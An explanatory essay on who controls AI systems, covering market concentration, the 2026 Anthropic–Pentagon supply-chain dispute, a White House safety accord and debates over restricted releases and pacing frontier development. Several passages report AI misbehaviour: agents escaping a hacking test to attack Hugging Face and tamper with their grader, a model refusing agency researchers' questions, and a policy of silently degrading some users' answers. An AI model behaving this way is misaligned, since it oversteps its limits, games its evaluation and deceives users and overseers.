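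### Where someone can steer an AI system

Developers train a model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialized chips. The training produces a set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model and, with some skill, retrain it to behave differently.

| Point of control | What the holder can do | Who holds it now | Who can override them |
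|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Supply, ration or cut off computing power | Nvidia, TSMC and the large cloud companies | Governments, through export controls and permits |
| Model weights | Copy, change or delete the model | The developer, or anyone who has downloaded an open model | Boards, courts and governments, though nobody can recall published weights |
| Training goals | Decide what the model aims for and refuses | The developer's researchers and executives | The board, and regulators in countries such as China |
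| Written rules for behaviour | Set out how the model should act | The developer | The board, regulators, and customers big enough to get their own version |
| Terms of use | Forbid some uses by contract | The developer and cloud companies that resell the model | Courts, and customers who can insist on other terms |
| Access | Choose who may use the model, and suspend them | The developer and cloud companies | Governments, through bans and export controls |
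| Deployment | Choose the AI's tasks, data and tools, and whether a person must approve its actions | The customer | Legislatures, courts, and the developer if it can cut off access |

Suppose a police ministry wants an AI system to list everyone who attended a rally. The developer forbids such uses in its terms and has trained its model to refuse. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer may notice the attempts and suspend the ministry's account. If it runs on a closed government network, the developer probably sees nothing, and the model's training is the only obstacle. A ministry that has the weights, enough chips and a few good engineers can train the refusal out, so a ruler who doesn't want to depend on an AI company needs all three.

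Developers can also steer customers by changing how other software connects to their models. When OpenAI changed these connections for GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications that relied on the model needed costly changes, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026).

People with the formal right to override a decision can't always do so. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and within five days agreed to take him back, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In selectorate theory terms, his winning coalition included his employees, who had no votes on the board.

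### How control could narrow

Building the best models costs so much that few organizations can try. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Some of these firms also own cloud services and popular applications, so they can favour their own models and disadvantage rivals that rent computing power from them.

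A lead could also become self-reinforcing if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and keeps its best model for its own researchers, who then work 50% faster than anyone else's. In a year they make 18 months' progress while their rivals make 12, so the lead grows from six months to a year. If the developer sells the model to everyone, its rivals' researchers speed up too. The OECD considers selective access to the most capable models a risk to competition, and developers already restrict some releases.

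Governments could put control of AI in fewer hands by keeping the strongest models secret. Rivals couldn't copy methods they had never seen, and journalists, judges and most legislators would struggle to find out what the models were doing. 80,000 Hours describes a classified project of this kind in an invented scenario. Even within the government, few people would have both the clearance and the technical knowledge to notice that something was wrong.

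In China, the leader's circle has already moved closer to the AI industry. The political scientist José Kaire notes in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026) that one of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the new Central Science and Technology Commission. The state has promoted AI firms that follow Xi's priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire suggests that people who grow rich this way could become an alternative base of support for the leader, giving him more room to ignore established elites. He could then use AI against insiders without replacing his winning coalition with machines, because the industry would supply new members who owed him their success. Kaire says it is too early to know how far this has gone.

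### How control could spread

The market for language models has become much more crowded. The OECD's figures show how quickly this happened.

| Measure | Earlier figure | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of language models | 9 (January 2024) | 47 |
| Active language models | 22 (January 2024) | 453 |
| Price index, adjusted for quality | 100 (January 2024) | just over 20 |
| Developers offering the best quality at some price | 2 (about three years earlier) | 8 |

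A developer usually stays in the last group for only a few months before someone overtakes it. But the group includes developers of cheap models that are far from the most capable, so its size doesn't mean that eight companies can build the strongest AI. The vast majority of leading models come from the United States or China. A ruler anywhere else may be able to choose among suppliers but still depend on one of those two governments.

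Falling prices don't always make AI cheaper to use. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and AI agents that carry out long tasks use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. If the price per token falls by 80% but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, spread control further than low prices do. A company can stop selling access to a model on its own servers, but it can't take back a copy on someone else's machine. But Brookings cites research by MIT and Georgia Tech which found that closed models still account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance.

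### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Railways are the standard example, because a second line between the same towns is expensive to build and carries passengers the first could have taken. Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable AI models would tend towards natural monopoly. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman found monopoly or oligopoly in parts of the AI supply chain and called for government action.

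Their case has two main parts. Training a leading model is very expensive, but answering one more question with it is cheap. A company with more users also collects more data, which lets it build a better model and attract still more users.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the cost of training protects a leader only briefly, because a rival can soon build an equally good model for far less. Each further improvement takes disproportionately more computing power, while better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's errors fall by about 7% each time its developer doubles the computing power. A rival that spends a quarter as much makes only about 15% more errors. If better methods also halve the computing power needed for a given result every six months, the rival can match the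 leader's original model a year later for a quarter of the cost.

They also argue that user data matters much less than it used to. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress then depends on how well engineers design the problems, which they can do without data from a billion users.

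Goldstein and Salib add that a little market power can be useful, which is why patents give inventors a temporary monopoly. Few people would invest in an invention that everyone could copy immediately. They think the AI industry is competitive and innovative enough that governments should leave its market structure alone for now.

They count three companies at the very front (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and perhaps xAI, and write that open models consistently match what the best models could do six months earlier. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which appeared in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the news article they cite for the six-month figure dates from November 2024, so it doesn't show how large the gap was in 2026. As evidence that catching up is cheap, they cite DeepSeek's report that it trained a model for $294,000. That sum excludes the cost of the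 base model, which DeepSeek itself put at nearly $6 million.

Even if the lag is still six months, it may matter more for power than for prices. A shopkeeper loses little by using an older model, but a government that has to defend its computer systems against the newest one could lose a great deal. Forethought's worry about exclusive access concerns this kind of gap. Goldstein and Salib also deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, where concentration is much greater.

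The essay is mainly about whether companies can overcharge their customers, but a company can have political power without being able to overcharge. As an illustration, Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which AI companies have no monopoly power and very thin profit margins but are still "immensely powerful".

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company or a government has the final say over what an AI system may do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company then sought assurances that the department wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United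 States. The department wanted access to Claude for all lawful purposes.

The disagreement mattered in practice because American law allows some of what Anthropic wanted to rule out. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't ban them, and agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without the warrant they might need to demand it from a phone company.

On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. This went further than cancelling the department's own contract, because it allowed the department to stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain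 Under FASCSA*.

| | Federal district court, California (27 August) | Federal appeals court, Washington (25 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the department acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
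| Result | Designation unlawful, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

The appeals court's majority decided that the department could exclude a supplier without showing that the supplier had hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had told the department a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malice.

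The majority also treated training as a form of control that continues after the sale. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version of Claude on government systems after delivering it, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. By that reasoning, almost any developer could count as a risk if its model might refuse an order. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited.

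The department had not given Anthropic the legally required notice and chance to respond, but the majority considered this a harmless error. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

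A think tank aligned with Trump sided with the department, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request for a rehearing was still pending then, and the exclusion from defence work remained in force.

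### Who was checking whom

Each side could describe itself as a check on the other. Anthropic could say that it refused, as officers and officials have done when asked to turn the state's power on citizens. Many surveillance laws date from a time when watching everybody took more staff than any agency had. If AI removes that practical limit before Congress writes a legal one, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few remaining obstacles to mass surveillance.

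The department could say that it was stopping a private company from overruling an elected government. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can limit what the armed forces do, but the public can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. A company that can forbid surveillance could later forbid something that most voters want. Soldiers also need to know before a battle whether their equipment will work.

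Both descriptions can be true, and neither settles what the department was entitled to do about the disagreement. It could have bought from another company and left its contractors free to use Claude elsewhere in their defence work. The appeals court accepted the department's argument that no milder measure would deal with the risk. If the ruling stands, suppliers have less freedom to set limits. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that officials could use the same power against other American companies whose restrictions interfere with government operations.

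A supplier's refusal restrains a government only if the other suppliers refuse too. Suppose five companies could do a job, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing it. The chance that all five refuse is about 33%, so the government finds a willing supplier about two times in three. With only one supplier, it would succeed one time in five. Competition therefore makes it harder for a company to dictate to a government, but easier for the government to bypass a company's objections. The threat of losing all defence work could also make each company less likely to refuse.

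The case is weaker evidence about fear of losing power. The department gave up a capable model to avoid the supplier's conditions, which suggests it cared a lot about control. But other companies sold similar models, so the sacrifice may have been small, and worry about a refusal in combat is enough to explain the decision. The California court's finding of retaliation suggests officials also resented public criticism. Neither court found that anyone wanted Claude in order to stay in office.

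### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, lists the accord's four main commitments. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities with strong internal controls, set up internal teams to do this, work with independent outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams.

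The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. An executive order he signed the same day directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but it places no duties on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The law firm adds that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. At the signing, though, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

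Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

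The Force must coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and plan responses to threats from AI. Those tasks can conflict when a safety measure would slow a company down. Clayton also oversees intelligence agencies that could be among the heaviest users of AI for surveillance. A White House task force can coordinate government departments, but only Congress could give it substantial new powers over companies.

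Members of the Force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. (SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, attended in its place.) The White House statement, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, sets two deadlines:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and should announce a process for its internal controls.
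- By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

Each company chooses its own auditor, and the committee is part of the company's own board, so both could be less independent than they sound. The published commitments also deal mainly with AI that nobody controls. The White House described the controls as a way to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. But an executive could order a model to favour him, or a government could use one to watch its opponents, without the model doing anything unexpected.

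### Who should have the last word

Accountability is a strong argument for letting elected governments decide. Voters can remove a government, and it has to publish its laws and answer to courts, while a company answers mainly to its owners. Narechania and Sitaraman base their proposals for regulation partly on this difference. They would consider having the government regulate AI companies' prices and products, finance competitors, and require more democratic governance.

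The main weakness of this position is that AI could help an elected government avoid being voted out. It also matters which part of the government decides. A law that Congress debates in public gives more people a chance to object than a decision by one cabinet secretary, and the Pentagon dispute was about a cabinet secretary's power. The argument from accountability gives the state no special claim to decide what AI does in countries without free elections.

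Tim Worstall, in a post for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, would rather leave AI's power with people who want to get rich. He was answering a *Guardian* piece that warned of private firms gaining the upper hand over governments. He thinks greed can be satisfied, but officials who want to run people's lives for their own good never stop. Private firms also have no police or courts of their own, and a firm that treats its customers badly can lose them to a rival.

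This works best if business leaders mostly want money, but the 2017 quarrel over control of OpenAI shows that some want much more. It also requires real rivals at every level. A developer can compete fiercely with other developers and still buy nearly all its chips from one supplier. The LPE Project's *antimonopoly and artificial intelligence* cites Taiwan's TSMC as a monopoly that raises political and security concerns as well as economic ones.

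Control by an international body appeals to people who think neither a company nor a country should win. If each government builds dangerous AI because it fears another will get there first, a body they all trust could remove the reason to hurry. The body could also work through very few suppliers, since TSMC dominates the production of advanced chips and a Dutch company, ASML, dominates the production of the machines that print them.

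In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, the Americans wanted inspections first, and the plan collapsed. An international body for AI would meet the same distrust, and its members would also have to agree on how to divide the votes. If it succeeded, its leaders might hold more power than any national government, with no rival to restrain them.

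Supporters of open release want the models themselves to be widely available. Brookings argues that the internet economy grew because anyone could build on open standards, and that large companies then used their control of data and computing power to shut others out. Publishing a model's weights lets people inspect it, change it and keep using it even if its maker objects. This gives a government's opponents the same tools as its supporters, if they can afford the chips to run them.

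Open release also gives those tools to the police ministry in the earlier example, which can remove any refusals it dislikes. It therefore weakens companies' power over governments more than it weakens governments' power over citizens. Criminals get the same models, and developers can't withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. Openness doesn't always reduce market concentration either, and the OECD warns that it can help a few companies draw everyone into their own products and standards.

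Public ownership would let citizens share AI's profits and help decide, through their representatives, what the models are for. The law article *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* lists a nationalized supply of computing power as a last resort if competition law can't stop large companies from cutting off their rivals. A public computing service could offer chips to universities and small firms on equal terms.

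A government that commanded the police and owned all the leading AI would have removed a rival centre of power. It could also become a rentier state, living off AI revenue as some states live off oil. A public developer that competed with private ones would avoid much of this danger, but it would need the money to keep up with companies that invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

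## Telling public-interest control from self-interested control

Companies, governments and supporters of international bodies all say they want control of AI for everyone's benefit. Public-interest control, also called benevolent governance, means acting on behalf of the people affected and being accountable to them. Self-interested control is used mainly to keep or strengthen the controller's own position. Telling them apart requires asking what the controller intends, who benefits from the results, and whether the people affected can correct or remove the controller.

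The answers often diverge.

| Controller | Intention | Who benefits | Can those affected correct or remove the controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson's stationary bandit, who builds a school to raise his own takings | Selfish | The bandit and the pupils | No |
| A president who improves hospitals only to win re-election | Selfish | The president and the patients | Yes |
| American lawmakers who banned alcohol from 1920 | Largely public-spirited | Some families, but also smugglers | Yes, and the ban ended in 1933 |
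| A dictator who sincerely wants to end hunger and forces farmers onto badly run collective farms | Public-spirited | Hardly anyone | No |

Intentions matter because the same AI system can serve different ends. *AI in Government*, an essay by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, points out that AI could speed up disability claims in the United States, where 30,000 people a year die waiting for a decision. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led unofficially until 2025, instead introduced an AI tool to help abolish about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. The essay calls Musk's vision a consolidation of power, while its supporters would say that the public gains from fewer rules. Even without settling that dispute, we can ask who could have stopped the project if it went wrong. According to the essay, the administration had fired independent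 inspectors general, and for months nobody knew who was accountable for DOGE's actions.

A selfish controller may treat people well only while he needs them, as Olson's bandit does. The online essay *The benevolence of the butcher* takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. It argues that if the owners of AI no longer needed other people, those people would depend on real kindness. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that citizens who can vote aren't relying on kindness, because the state can tax the owners by force. He thinks democracy could survive even if nobody's work had any value, as long as the army really served the voters. The essay predicts that institutions will decay once the powerful no longer need the public, whereas Christiano expects formal rules to matter more, because reliable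 machines would carry them out as written.

### The case for a benevolent controller

A controller who needs few people's consent can act quickly. A company can withdraw a dangerous model in an afternoon, while a legislature may take years to pass a law.

Central control can also solve a coordination problem. Each developer may want to spend longer on safety but fear that its rivals won't. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks. But developers may avoid such cooperation because they could be prosecuted under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

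The strongest reason for central control is that it could restrain dangerous uses. Suppose ten developers could each release a model that helps people make biological weapons, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding it back. The chance that all ten hold it back is about 35%, compared with 90% for a single developer with the same judgement. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious actor decides for everyone. But if the model were harmless and useful, a single overcautious developer would be much more likely to keep it from the public than ten independent ones.

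Anthropic makes a version of this case for careful developers and democratic countries. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that a leading company can pull others towards better practices. For example, he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a race to build superintelligence is a lot to accept in exchange for safety practices he considers far from adequate.

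### Why good intentions are not enough

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that unchecked power makes people unfree even when its holder is kind. A slave whose master never beats him still has to watch the master's moods and stay in his favour. Pettit calls this domination. By his account, a company that could cut off anyone's access to essential AI would dominate its users even if it never did so.

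Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On this view, if a kind master will almost certainly leave a slave alone, his power to interfere takes away less freedom than Pettit thinks. But an outsider can rarely be that certain about a controller. Pettit also thinks a government can interfere without dominating anyone if the people it governs share control over how it does so. His argument is therefore a reason to make a controller answerable, even when an emergency justifies giving someone unusual powers.

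In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski criticizes the leading AI companies on similar grounds. He accepts that many of their leaders are thoughtful people facing serious dangers, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". He describes an Anthropic policy under which the model could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. Konwinski's main complaint is that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

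A good controller's successors may also be worse. If each new leader independently has an 80% chance of being public-spirited, the chance that the next five all are is about 33%. A founder who builds a system that nobody can override passes it on to every one of those successors. This is one reason OpenAI's founders wanted a guarantee in 2017 that no single person would keep control, whatever happened to the three of them. Shareholders can also change a company's priorities. According to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety and commercial interests.

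Controllers can also be wrong about their own motives. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), participants read the same evidence from a lawsuit and predicted what a judge would award. Those playing the injured party predicted more than those playing the defendant, even though both groups could earn a bonus for accuracy. The gap was smaller when people learned their role only after reading the evidence. The head of an AI company already knows his role when he weighs the evidence about AI. He may sincerely conclude that the world is safest if his company leads, and still be biased by what he stands to gain.

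### Bootleggers and Baptists

In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle explained how people with opposite motives can support the same law. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on supporting it. The bootleggers' profits didn't make the Baptists insincere or show whether the ban was a good idea.

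In AI, the same person can have both motives. A developer has reason to restrict access to a model if it fears that criminals will misuse the model, or if it wants to keep the model's best abilities for itself. Either motive can also lead a developer to ask the government to license powerful models. Licensing might prevent disasters while protecting established companies from newcomers who can't afford the legal fees.

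Regulatory capture happens when an agency serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses his argument to answer President Trump's question about when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. If Stigler is right, they normally seek rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. But an industry's support for a rule doesn't prove capture, because companies also gain from rules that keep a careless rival from discrediting the whole industry.

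### When danger becomes a reason to seize power

A threat to human survival can appear to justify almost anything. A 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths. Anyone who believes that figure and claims they can remove the risk could use it to defend censorship or suspending elections. A real danger can also serve as a pretext. After an arson attack on the German parliament in February 1933, the government suspended basic civil liberties by emergency decree, which stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell.

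David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, says Anthropic exaggerates dangers for commercial gain. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him accusing the company of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks accepted that losing control of AI and widespread job losses were legitimate worries, but saw no evidence to justify as much concern as Anthropic expressed. He also said that requiring tests before release would create a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle licensing offices known for their queues.

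Fear of losing the AI race can justify power in the same way. The New Indian Express quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. On that reasoning, a government could use the race to excuse running secret projects, removing safety rules or pressuring companies that object. So someone who distrusts Anthropic's warnings for this reason should be equally careful with the government's.

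### How much a controller's behaviour reveals

Consider a hypothetical group of 100 public-spirited and 100 self-interested controllers. If 95 of the public-spirited controllers and 90 of the self-interested ones say they have good intentions, then 95 of the 185 who say so are public-spirited. Such a statement should therefore raise the estimated probability that a controller is public-spirited from 50% to only about 51%. If 80 public-spirited and 20 self-interested controllers accept a binding outside audit, acceptance should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

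| What the controller does | Public-spirited who do it | Self-interested who do it | Chance that someone who does it is public-spirited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professes good intentions | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Restricts access on safety grounds | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Accepts an auditor it can choose and dismiss | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Accepts a binding outside audit | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Refuses a binding outside audit | 20% | 80% | 20% |

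The figures are invented, but the comparison applies more widely. An action is good evidence of a controller's motive only when one type of controller is much more likely to take it than the other. Accepting a binding audit distinguishes the two because a self-interested controller has more to hide and more to lose.

Accepting an audit becomes weaker evidence of public-interest motives once customers and voters reward it, because more of the self-interested controllers will then accept one. If 60% of them do, the estimated chance that a controller who accepts a binding audit is acting in the public interest falls from 80% to 57%. The audit would still be worth having because it might catch a controller whom everyone had misjudged, which promises and expressions of concern can't do.

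### Five practical tests

These considerations suggest five questions to ask about any rule that someone proposes in the name of safety:

1. **Does the rule bind its author?** A company that wants to restrain only its competitors may be protecting its position.
2. **Is it proportionate to a demonstrated danger?** The size of an imagined catastrophe can't be the only evidence, or there would be no limit to what the rule could demand.
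3. **Can outsiders verify it?** If they can't, the public has only the controller's word.
4. **Does it expire?** A controller who has to renew the rule must justify it again after the emergency has passed.
5. **Who gains?** A gain for the author doesn't make a rule bad, but it is a reason to check the other answers more carefully.

A controller can fail one of these tests for good reasons. A ban on private nuclear weapons shouldn't expire, and a government may have to act before a danger has hurt anyone.

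OpenAI's decision to withhold its GPT-2 model in 2019 shows how the tests can give conflicting results. Blaze Media's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that Amodei was the company's research director at the time, and that OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation and spam. The model looks primitive today, so the article treats the warning as a reason to demand better evidence for the next one. The danger was mostly undemonstrated, but OpenAI released smaller versions in stages and the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The restriction was temporary and imposed little burden, as a cautious developer's restrictions should when it doesn't know how dangerous a model is.

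### Restricted releases in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI rated its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first to reach a "Critical" level of hacking ability. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that the company paused training for just over two weeks, then released the model to a limited set of users. OpenAI planned to widen access to Astra but limit its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The version for ordinary users refuses advanced hacking requests.

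In July, some of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computers unrelated to the hacking test they were taking, though nobody had asked them to, according to The New Indian Express. That earlier incident gave the company reason for caution, but it doesn't fully justify the restriction, because limiting what customers can do won't stop a model from misbehaving inside the company that built it.

The restriction also limited OpenAI less than everyone else, since its own researchers could still work with the full model. The training pause was a more convincing sacrifice. Anthropic went further in one respect by delaying a frontier model's use inside the company, according to Digi24's Romanian report *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*.

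OpenAI decided which testers could use the model's full hacking abilities and gave no public end date for the restriction. Those testers could find and fix weaknesses before criminals had similar tools. Everyone else had to trust OpenAI to choose testers well. OpenAI gave up sales but kept an advantage over anyone without access, so either caution or ambition could explain the arrangement.

Anthropic's policy of silently giving some users worse answers, which Konwinski described, does less well on the tests. Users couldn't tell when it was happening, and it targeted people who might become competitors. Even if the policy also kept dangerous abilities from careless developers, as a defender could say, Anthropic could have pursued that aim openly by refusing such requests and telling users why.

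Governments can restrict models badly too. Mowshowitz's *AI #175* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable returned after a few weeks' suspension, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was still waiting for the government's verdict. He says the Fable episode set a precedent for using export controls on models, or ordering companies to take them down at 90 minutes' notice because of a misunderstanding. A short deadline makes sense if a model is already causing harm. However, officials who can act that fast without published criteria have the kind of unchecked power Pettit warns about, even if they mean well.

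### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asks the industry to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that developers had begun to lose control of their models.

Amodei's main example was the July incident, in which about 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment of OpenAI's hacking test. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and agents tried to compromise the system grading them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

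He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries, with legal permission to coordinate, would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind expressed support for the idea. Trump rejected it and called fear of AI a "hoax". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which saw it as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

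On 30 November Amodei followed this with five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and the pacing of frontier AI development. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, which could make a law more likely.

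#### Whether the rules would bind Anthropic

Anthropic had begun to follow some of them itself. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, have had access similar to that of employees since mid-October. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling that delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

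Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference is understandable, because a company that waited three months alone could fall behind, but Anthropic has still accepted only about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it proposes for everyone.

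The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, listed more choices that seemed to contradict the company's warnings. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, these included making $500 billion in deals for computing power and dropping a commitment to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that its models were safe. Amodei responded by citing decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence, such as delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and defying the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that they did, but thinks other considerations forced some of them.

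A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress gave critics better evidence than the essays did. It would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement defending the bill from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the bill was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model, with support from an independent evaluator, and he promised to clarify what states could still regulate.

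Amodei's November essay is stricter. He wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company seeking only its own protection would be unlikely to ask for that. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, his proposals would let officials block a model's training and internal use as well as its public release. But supporting a bill would commit Anthropic to more than an essay does, so the legislation it supports in the next Congress will be better evidence of its motives.

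#### Whether the danger justifies them

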